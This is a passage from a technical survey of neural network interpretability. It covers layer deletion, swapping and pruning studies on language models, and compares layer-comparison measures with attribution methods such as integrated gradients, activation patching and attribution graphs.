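A successful stitch is fairly weak evidence that two networks compute the same thing. Like a probe, the map learns from the task, and accuracy could stay surprisingly high even when one network had trained on ImageNet and the other on celebrity photographs. Success shows that the later layers of network 2 can use what a linear map extracts from network 1. Failure is harder to interpret, because a working map may exist that training didn't find.

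### Removing layers that change little

Residual connections make it possible to run a more drastic test by deleting a layer and passing its input straight to the next one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that Veit and colleagues did this to ResNets in 2016 with little damage, but that convolutional networks without residual connections did not tolerate it. The paper repeated the test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of next-token prediction error.

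Two papers from March 2024 turned this into a way of shrinking language models. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measured the angle between the last token's vector before layer l and its vector n layers later:

d(l, l + n) = (1/π) · arccos(xₗ · xₗ₊ₙ / (‖xₗ‖ · ‖xₗ₊ₙ‖))

They averaged this angular distance over many texts, found the block of n layers with the smallest value and deleted it. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored single layers by block influence, averaged over all tokens:

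BI(l) = 1 − average of xₗ · xₗ₊₁ / (‖xₗ‖ · ‖xₗ₊₁‖)

They then deleted the layers with the lowest scores, whether or not these were adjacent.

For one layer and one token, angular distance and block influence contain the same information. If a layer turns the vector by 18 degrees, the angular distance is 0.1 and the block influence is 1 − cos 18°, or 0.049. The two scores can differ for a block of several layers. If one layer turns the vector by 18 degrees and the next turns it back, each layer has a block influence of 0.049, but the angular distance across the pair is 0.

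Gromov and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in Qwen models. These figures come from models that were briefly fine-tuned after the deletion, a step called "healing", so they don't strictly describe frozen networks. But healing improved MMLU accuracy only modestly, and accuracy also stayed nearly flat before the drop without it.

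Men and colleagues did not retrain the models in their main comparison. For the smaller models, their results on MMLU differ sharply from those on XSum, a test of summarising news articles.

| Model | Parameters removed (%) | MMLU before | MMLU after | XSum before | XSum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1 | 45.39 | 43.96 | 19.40 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.6 | 55.00 | 54.69 | 23.45 | 17.59 |
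| Baichuan2 7B | 24.2 | 53.87 | 45.77 | 20.82 | 0.04 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 24.7 | 59.50 | 52.11 | 25.02 | 15.14 |

The introduction of *ShortGPT* gives the pruned Llama 2 13B's score as 52.2 instead of 54.69, which would still be a small loss. Removing 27.1 per cent of a compressed version of Llama 2 7B raised its perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78, while its MMLU score went from 43.17 to 43.35. A model can evidently become much worse at predicting text without scoring lower on a multiple-choice exam.

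As Men and colleagues note, later layers change the stream's direction less even before training because the stream grows, so a low block influence doesn't prove that a layer learned nothing useful. Much can also depend on one part of a layer. In the last layer of Llama 2 7B, deleting the attention step raised perplexity only from 7.60 to 7.65, but deleting the MLP raised it to 12.35.

CKA can also be a poor guide to which layers to delete. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) found that removing the layer chosen by CKA from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 9.6 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for a layer chosen by measuring how the outputs changed when two layers traded places. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3 and 10.2 per cent. These results come from one model and one text collection, so the size of the gap may not carry over to others.

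### Which abilities fail first

Gromov and colleagues found that removing any number of layers from Llama 2 70B lowered its scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Even so, the flat MMLU curves later led to talk of "lossless" pruning.

*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) studied test-time scaling, in which a model gets better answers by writing out more reasoning. It found that removing even one or two layers could make performance on long reasoning problems collapse, while scores on knowledge tests stayed stable.

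Fine-tuning only partly repairs this. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), pruned models recovered their performance on classification more readily than on reasoning that required them to generate text. They had lasting trouble with arithmetic and keeping track of parentheses. The main experiments used modest amounts of data and computing power, so longer retraining might recover more.

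Accumulated errors are an obvious explanation. A model that completes each of 200 steps correctly with probability 0.999 gets through all of them 82 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for a model with probability 0.99 per step. A multiple-choice test with one-letter answers would hardly distinguish between the two models.

But accumulation can't be the whole explanation. Performance on HellaSwag fell immediately, even though the test is multiple choice. When Gromov and colleagues had models write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions, accuracy stayed flat over a range of pruning, as it had without the reasoning. Some computations seem to need the deleted layers in a way that recalling a fact doesn't, and the lasting trouble with arithmetic also suggests this.

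### Swapping and repeating layers

Deleting a layer removes its contribution. Swapping two layers keeps both contributions but changes their order, so it tests whether one layer depends on the output of the other.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer and swapped each adjacent pair of layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, testing the effects on a million tokens of text. Except when the changes were at the ends of the network, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, while swapping the last two was catastrophic only in the Pythia models. In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions.

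Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to propose four stages.

| Stage | Proposed role | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join tokens into words and names | Great sensitivity to deletion; more attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Better probe accuracy, but little progress in the logit lens |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Logit lens approaches the output; neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
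| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The interventions alone support the view that the early layers are sensitive to intervention, the middle layers are robust and, in some models, the final layers are sensitive too. The evidence for dividing the middle layers into two stages comes from the logit lens and the neuron counts. Because the logit lens is often inaccurate in earlier layers, the point where predictions seem to begin may partly reflect where the lens starts to work.

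Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged many middle layers at once. Their cleanest evidence comes from Llama 2 7B, whose weights they never changed, because the usual tests for BERT include fine-tuning. From least to most harmful, the main changes were:

1. running the middle layers in random order;
2. running them in reverse order;
3. running them all on the same input and averaging the results;
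4. skipping them;
5. replacing each of them with a copy of the centre layer.

Replacing middle layers with copies of the centre layer quickly reduced performance to the level of guessing, so the layers weren't interchangeable even though their activations were similar, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space but perform different functions in it. Repetition may itself also hurt performance, since adding much the same contribution many times could push the stream far outside the range that later layers received in training.

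Reasoning tasks depended more on layer order than common-sense tasks did. For instance, when the middle layers were averaged, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, where they fell steeply.

Garcia compares two tests that could each be used to measure whether layers are redundant. Replacement copies one layer's weights into another layer's place, while interchange swaps the two layers. Garcia measures the effect of both with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. Interchange never did more damage than replacement in the tested models. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layers chosen by interchange did several times less damage than deleting layers chosen by replacement, but in Llama 3.1 8B the damage was about the same. A claim that two layers are "redundant" is therefore incomplete without the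 name of the test.

### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

If a model uses its depth to solve a problem in steps, later layers should depend on what earlier ones computed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* tests this by skipping layer s and measuring how much each later layer's contribution changes:

change at layer l = ‖cₗ − c′ₗ‖ / ‖cₗ‖

Here cₗ is what layer l normally adds to the stream, and c′ₗ is what it adds after the skip. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten GSM8K problems, skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, although it affected the current prediction about as much.

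The researchers then skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. This probably means that the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next token and seldom computes intermediate results for later use.

This is consistent with the damage to long reasoning, because a late layer can change which token the model writes, and the model then reads that token as input to every later step. The experiment keeps the text fixed, so it doesn't measure this effect.

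The study also found no tendency for the model to rely more on later layers when mathematics problems were harder or when questions required combining more facts, using 20 examples at each level. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the analysis to Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning, and again found that the models underused their depth. It also calls for better-validated measures of effective depth.

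The architecture doesn't seem to force this pattern. The Llama study also trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics, and in these models, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. This result comes from only a few examples, but it suggests that the training data and objective also matter.

Their last test fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14-billion-parameter version. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, which they take as a sign that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. This evidence is less convincing than the skipping experiments because the error of such a map depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. The larger model could compute something new in a low-variance direction with little effect on the error. Stitching the two models together would test whether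 what the maps miss matters.

### Rare inputs and backup layers

Average scores can hide a layer's importance. Suppose a model needs a layer for one question in 200. Deleting that layer would lower the score on a 1,000-question test by at most half a percentage point, well below the usual sampling error of about 1.5 points. Garcia found that the most replaceable pair of layers in GPT-2 Medium had an average KL divergence of 0.036 over 100 prompts, but 0.25 on the worst prompt. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports the largest change instead of the average for this reason, though it uses only ten problems, which are too few to find rare cases.

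Deleting one layer at a time can also miss redundancy between layers. If two layers write the same information into the stream, the model can lose either one without harm but not both. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections encourage this redundancy. Deleting layers in pairs would expose some of it, but would take 496 tests for a 32-layer model instead of 32.

Deletion can also exaggerate a layer's importance, because the next layer receives vectors unlike those it received in training. Gromov and colleagues deleted the deepest layers except the last. Question-answering accuracy quickly fell to near guessing, but after fine-tuning to repair the damage, which they call healing, it was about as good as when they deleted the block chosen by angular distance. They conclude that healing mainly repaired the mismatch where the layers had been. Some of the damage from deletion therefore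 comes from this mismatch rather than lost knowledge, although fine-tuning could also have rebuilt part of what the deleted layers did.

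## Comparison with attribution on single examples

Deleting a layer tests how much a network's outputs depend on that layer, usually averaged over many inputs. Attribution explains one output on one input, such as a classifier's score for a single photograph. Attribution is easy to confuse with layer comparison because both can use the same frozen network and saved activations.

### Integrated gradients

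The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one input number changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show how this can fail. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1.

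Their method, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The baseline represents the absence of information, such as a black image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the output to explain, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient of the function above is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5. The attribution to x is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

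The same idea works for hidden units. As the input moves along its path, the hidden activations trace a curve, and *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) integrates along that curve instead of the input path.

Suppose a classifier takes layer B of the four-word example as input, and its score for "animal" is the negative of the second centred coordinate. "Cat", at (−0.5, −1.5), scores 1.5. The baseline is the mean of the four words, (0, 0). Everywhere on the path from the baseline to "cat", the gradient is 0 for the first coordinate and −1 for the second, so the attributions are −0.5 × 0 = 0 and −1.5 × −1 = 1.5.

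With "car" as the baseline, the second coordinate gets 3. With "bug", it gets 0, because "bug" has the same score as "cat". All three values are correct, but an attribution is incomplete without its baseline, because the first value explains why "cat" scores higher than the average word, the second why it scores higher than "car", and the third why it scores no higher than "bug".

The attribution also depends on the path from the baseline to the input. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be switched from baseline to actual values, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, though they argue that integrated gradients is the only single-path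 method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness under four other sets of conditions.

### Activation patching

Activation patching changes the computation instead of taking derivatives. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs:

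1. Run the network on a clean input and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted input, which lacks the information of interest.
3. Repeat one of these runs with one component's activation replaced by its value from the other, and measure how the output changes.

Putting a component's clean value into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the output, and putting its corrupted value into the clean run tests whether it is necessary.

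In the four-word example, let "cat" be the clean input and "car" the corrupted one. Copying the second coordinate of "cat" into the run on "car" raises the score from −1.5 to 1.5, while copying the first does not change it. If "bug" is the corrupted input, neither patch changes the score, so the result depends on the pair of inputs.

A component can also seem unnecessary because another one does the same job, as with backup layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and gives it as the main reason causal methods can support several incompatible explanations.

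Automated methods use patching to find circuits, small sets of components and connections that reproduce most of a model's performance on a task. ACDC tests the connections one at a time and removes those with little effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects from gradients, and EAP-IG averages those gradients along a path, much like integrated gradients.

A task usually has more than one circuit. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Different circuit diagrams are therefore weak evidence of different computations. *Certified Circuits*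 (2026) reports that even paraphrasing the prompts can change a circuit markedly, and proposes a way to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

### Attribution graphs

Patching one component shows its effect on the output, but not the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws those steps as a graph for one prompt.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
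2. Run the prompt with these features in place of the MLPs. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values, and add error terms so that the activations and outputs match the original exactly.
3. Compute the link from feature s to a later feature t as aₛ · wₛₜ. Here aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is the amount that one unit of s adds to the input of t directly, without passing through other features.
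4. Remove the features and links that have the least influence on the output. The default settings leave about a tenth of the nodes and reduce the share of behaviour explained by only 20 per cent.
5. Suppress or amplify features in the original model and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph had two main paths. One ran from "plays" and "sport" to features for sports in general, and the other ran from the name to features for basketball. Suppressing either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other group, which supports the claim that the paths run in parallel.

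The graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, which may differ from the model's own. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that removing the first feature had on the second in the real model. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later, but errors compounded over further layers. Without error terms, the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model reproduced that model's next token on only half of the test prompts.

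The graphs also don't show how attention patterns are computed, because they hold those patterns fixed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Aunt" with "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to include attention. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open-source library tested on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

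An attribution graph is also a poor guide to how many layers content persists through. On a prompt about capital cities, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read but hides the repeated processing that a layer comparison is meant to find.

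### One score and one arrangement

| | Layer comparison | Integrated gradients | Activation patching | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which inputs lie close together at each depth? | How much did each part contribute to this output? | Does this component carry the difference between two inputs? | Which steps led to this token? |
| Input | A fixed set of inputs | One input and a baseline | A clean and a corrupted input | One prompt |
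| Output | A score for each layer or pair of layers | One number per part | A change in the output | Features joined by weighted links |
| Unit of explanation | A whole layer | An input part or hidden unit | A neuron, attention head or connection | A learned feature at one token |
| Evidence against the answer | Shuffled inputs or an untrained network score as high | The attributions stay the same when the weights are randomised | Other reasonable corrupted inputs reverse the result | Changing a feature in the real model doesn't have the predicted effect |

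The attribution for "cat" explains one score but doesn't show that animals lie close together. A second classifier could take layer A as input and score "animal" as −3 times the first centred coordinate. It would give all four words the same scores as the classifier on layer B does. Its attribution for "cat" would also be 1.5 for one coordinate and 0 for the other, even though the nearest neighbour of "cat" in layer A is "car".

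Layer comparison can't explain a single input. With one input, each column's mean is the input's own value, so centring leaves only zeros and CKA becomes 0/0. With two inputs, centring leaves two opposite points in each layer, so CKA is always 1 unless the points coincide. CKA needs at least three inputs to distinguish between arrangements.

### Why averaging attributions does not compare layers

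Averaging attributions over a dataset does not describe the whole layer, because the average contains no information about which inputs are alike. For the classifier on layer B, the second coordinate gets an attribution of 1.5 for each animal and −1.5 for each vehicle, which averages to 0. Averaging absolute values avoids this cancellation and gives 0 for the spelling coordinate and 1.5 for the category coordinate. But the classifier on layer A gives the same averages for spelling and category, even though CKA between the layers is only 0.22.

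Keeping the attributions separate doesn't solve the problem either. If each layer's attributions are put in a table with one row per word, the CKA between the two tables is 1, because both contain only the category coordinate. Spelling accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in layer A, but it is missing from that layer's table because the classifier ignores it. If the classifier scored spelling instead, the attributions would change completely while the layers stayed the same.

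In language models, the relevant units also differ between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* extracts a separate circuit for each prompt from a single forward pass. Makou and colleagues note that circuits found in this way for one grammatical task fall into families, so an average over prompts could describe a circuit the model never uses.

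*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows how many choices such an average requires, even for different phrasings of a single fact. Tokens change position from one phrasing to another, so the method adds up each feature's scores over all positions. It discards features that move in opposite directions in different phrasings, then combines the rest with a power mean:

combined score = ((1/m) Σₚ Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where m is the number of phrasings and Φ(p) is the feature's normalised score in phrasing p. Suppose that one feature scores 1 on both of two phrasings, and another scores 2 on one and 0 on the other. With ρ = 1/2, the combined scores are 1 and 0.5. With ρ = 2, they are 1 and 1.41, so the order reverses. The first setting favours features that recur, and the second favours features that matter greatly for one phrasing.

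Ameisen and colleagues also average the links between features over many texts. Each average is for a pair of features, whereas each entry in the tables that CKA compares is for a pair of inputs. The averages depend heavily on which features tend to be active together, so some links with extremely small weights rank among the strong ones.

### Curves and graphs that combine both kinds of evidence

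Averaging patching effects over many pairs of inputs at each layer gives a curve over depth. If each patch replaces the vector of a single token, the curve shows at which layers that vector carries information the output depends on. Patching an entire layer is uninformative because all later layers then compute exactly what they computed in the clean run, which restores the output at every depth. The single-token curve covers a dataset and has the same horizontal axis as a layer comparison, but it measures an effect on one kind of output, so it won't show a relation that persists through every layer without affecting that output.

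*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) connects probing with attribution by building attribution graphs for the score of a linear probe on a chosen layer instead of the model's next token. The probe tests over many inputs whether a concept such as toxicity is decodable at that layer, and each graph shows which earlier features produced the probe's score on one prompt. The graphs for 100 prompts per concept varied considerably but had a core of features in common. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

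### Directed simplicial complexes

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) builds a simplicial complex from interventions on a chosen set of inputs. Persistent homology also uses a simplicial complex, but here the points are hidden neurons instead of inputs. A directed edge from one neuron to another means that suppressing the first changes the second.

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as 128 that the network clearly assigns to one class.
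2. Pick a group of neurons and gradually reduce their activations to zero by moving each input as little as possible. Moving the inputs keeps the activations within what the network can actually produce, which setting neurons to zero directly might not.
3. Test whether the activation of another neuron changes by more than a small margin across the inputs. If it does, add a directed simplex from the group to that neuron, provided that all the simplex's faces are already in the complex.
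4. Label the simplex with the share of the group's activation that has to disappear before the effect becomes detectable and stays so. If one of its faces has a higher label, use that label instead.

Bleher tested the method on small networks that sort points in a plane into four quadrants. In one handcrafted network, four neurons in the first layer detect whether x and y are positive or negative, and four in the second combine these signs into quadrants. The complex for each quadrant had ten edges and four triangles. Its earliest edges joined the quadrant's neuron to its two detectors, in both directions. The network has no backward connections, but the backward edges appear because moving an input to switch off the quadrant neuron also weakens its detectors.

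The complex also did not capture the main operation in this network. A neuron for the upper right quadrant should respond only if both x and y are positive, but no triangle joins it to the two detectors, because the triangle would need an edge between the detectors and suppressing one has no effect on the other. For the triangles that do appear, the test checks only that suppressing the neurons together has an effect. It does not compare that effect with the effect of suppressing each neuron alone.

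Bleher compared the edges with the results of ACDC, EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, on four input sets for each of two handcrafted networks. In 26 of the 32 comparisons, the other method kept every edge that both kinds of method could represent. The other methods' scores ranked those edges above other connections with a mean AUC of 0.86, where random scores would give 0.5. This is encouraging, but only a third to a half of the edges, and none of the triangles, could appear in a circuit. Neither network was trained, so the comparison doesn't show that the method recovers learned computations.

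A control with untrained networks is another reason for caution. The table shows the size of each complex for one design, counting neurons, edges and higher simplices.

| Quadrant | Trained | Untrained, three random starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 48, 100, 10 |
| 2 | 220 | 370, 419, 8 |
| 3 | 132 | 62, 38, 20 |
| 4 | 38 | 10, 27, 58 |

The trained network classified 99.7 per cent of points correctly and the untrained networks about 25 per cent. Yet five of the twelve complexes from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant. In the other design, all twelve were smaller, but the largest had 327 simplices, compared with 346 after training. As Bleher concludes, neither the size nor the dimension of a complex shows that its structure was learned.

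A complex includes neurons from all hidden layers, so comparing two complexes from the same network compares sets of inputs, not layers. The method is closer to circuit discovery than to layer comparison, although, like layer comparison, it depends on a fixed set of inputs. It also takes a lot of computation, since a network with 1,000 hidden neurons would have up to about a billion candidate triangles.

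### Sanity checks and impossibility results

An attribution can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests for this by randomising a trained network's weights and comparing the saliency maps, which highlight the important pixels, before and after. The gradient of a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, is (w₁, w₂), so it changes with the weights. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, the original tests showed that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were insensitive to the weights. A companion test uses a network trained on shuffled labels, which should also change the maps.

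Later experiments made the verdict less certain. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) applied integrated gradients to an Inception image classifier and found that the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised, so the method passed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed when pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. Passing is weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

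Other limits are mathematical. For example, suppose two functions of one input are both 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 1, but the first rises steadily while the second rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both, yet increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves more generally that knowing only the attribution from a complete and linear method, such as integrated gradients, may be no better than random guessing for predicting how the model responds to small changes in the input. A method is linear if its attribution for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions.

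The theorem allows for very flexible models. For the linear classifier on layer B, an attribution of 1.5 for a change of −1.5 gives the exact slope. With a deep network, it is safer to change the input and observe the output.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. When two inputs carry nearly the same information and equally accurate models can rely on either one, a ranking that is faithful to each model changes from model to model. A ranking that stays the same must misdescribe some of the models or leave the two inputs unranked. The result matters most for claims about which inputs are important in the world, since an attribution for one frozen network can still be faithful to that network.

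Layer comparison has its own failures, such as giving high scores by chance and finding structure that the network never uses. Like attribution, it can also find structure in random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives examples for attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. For probes, this removed some false findings and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

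### Choosing a method for a question

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which pixels made the network label this photograph a wolf? | Integrated gradients with a stated baseline, followed by changing those pixels |
| Which attention head carries the name needed to complete this sentence? | Activation patching with several corrupted sentences |
| What intermediate steps led to this answer? | An attribution graph, checked by changing features in the real model |
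| At what depth do photographs of the same animal become neighbours? | Neighbourhood overlap with the labels at each layer |
| Did fine-tuning rearrange the middle layers? | CKA and neighbourhood overlap between the two versions of each layer |
| Does the network use the way a layer groups animals? | Changing that grouping for many inputs and measuring the outputs |

The last question needs both kinds of method. In layer B, one could first confirm that animals are neighbours, then swap the second coordinate between animals and vehicles and measure the scores. With the classifier above, every score would change sign. If the classifier used only the first coordinate, the swap would change the neighbours just as much but leave every score the same.
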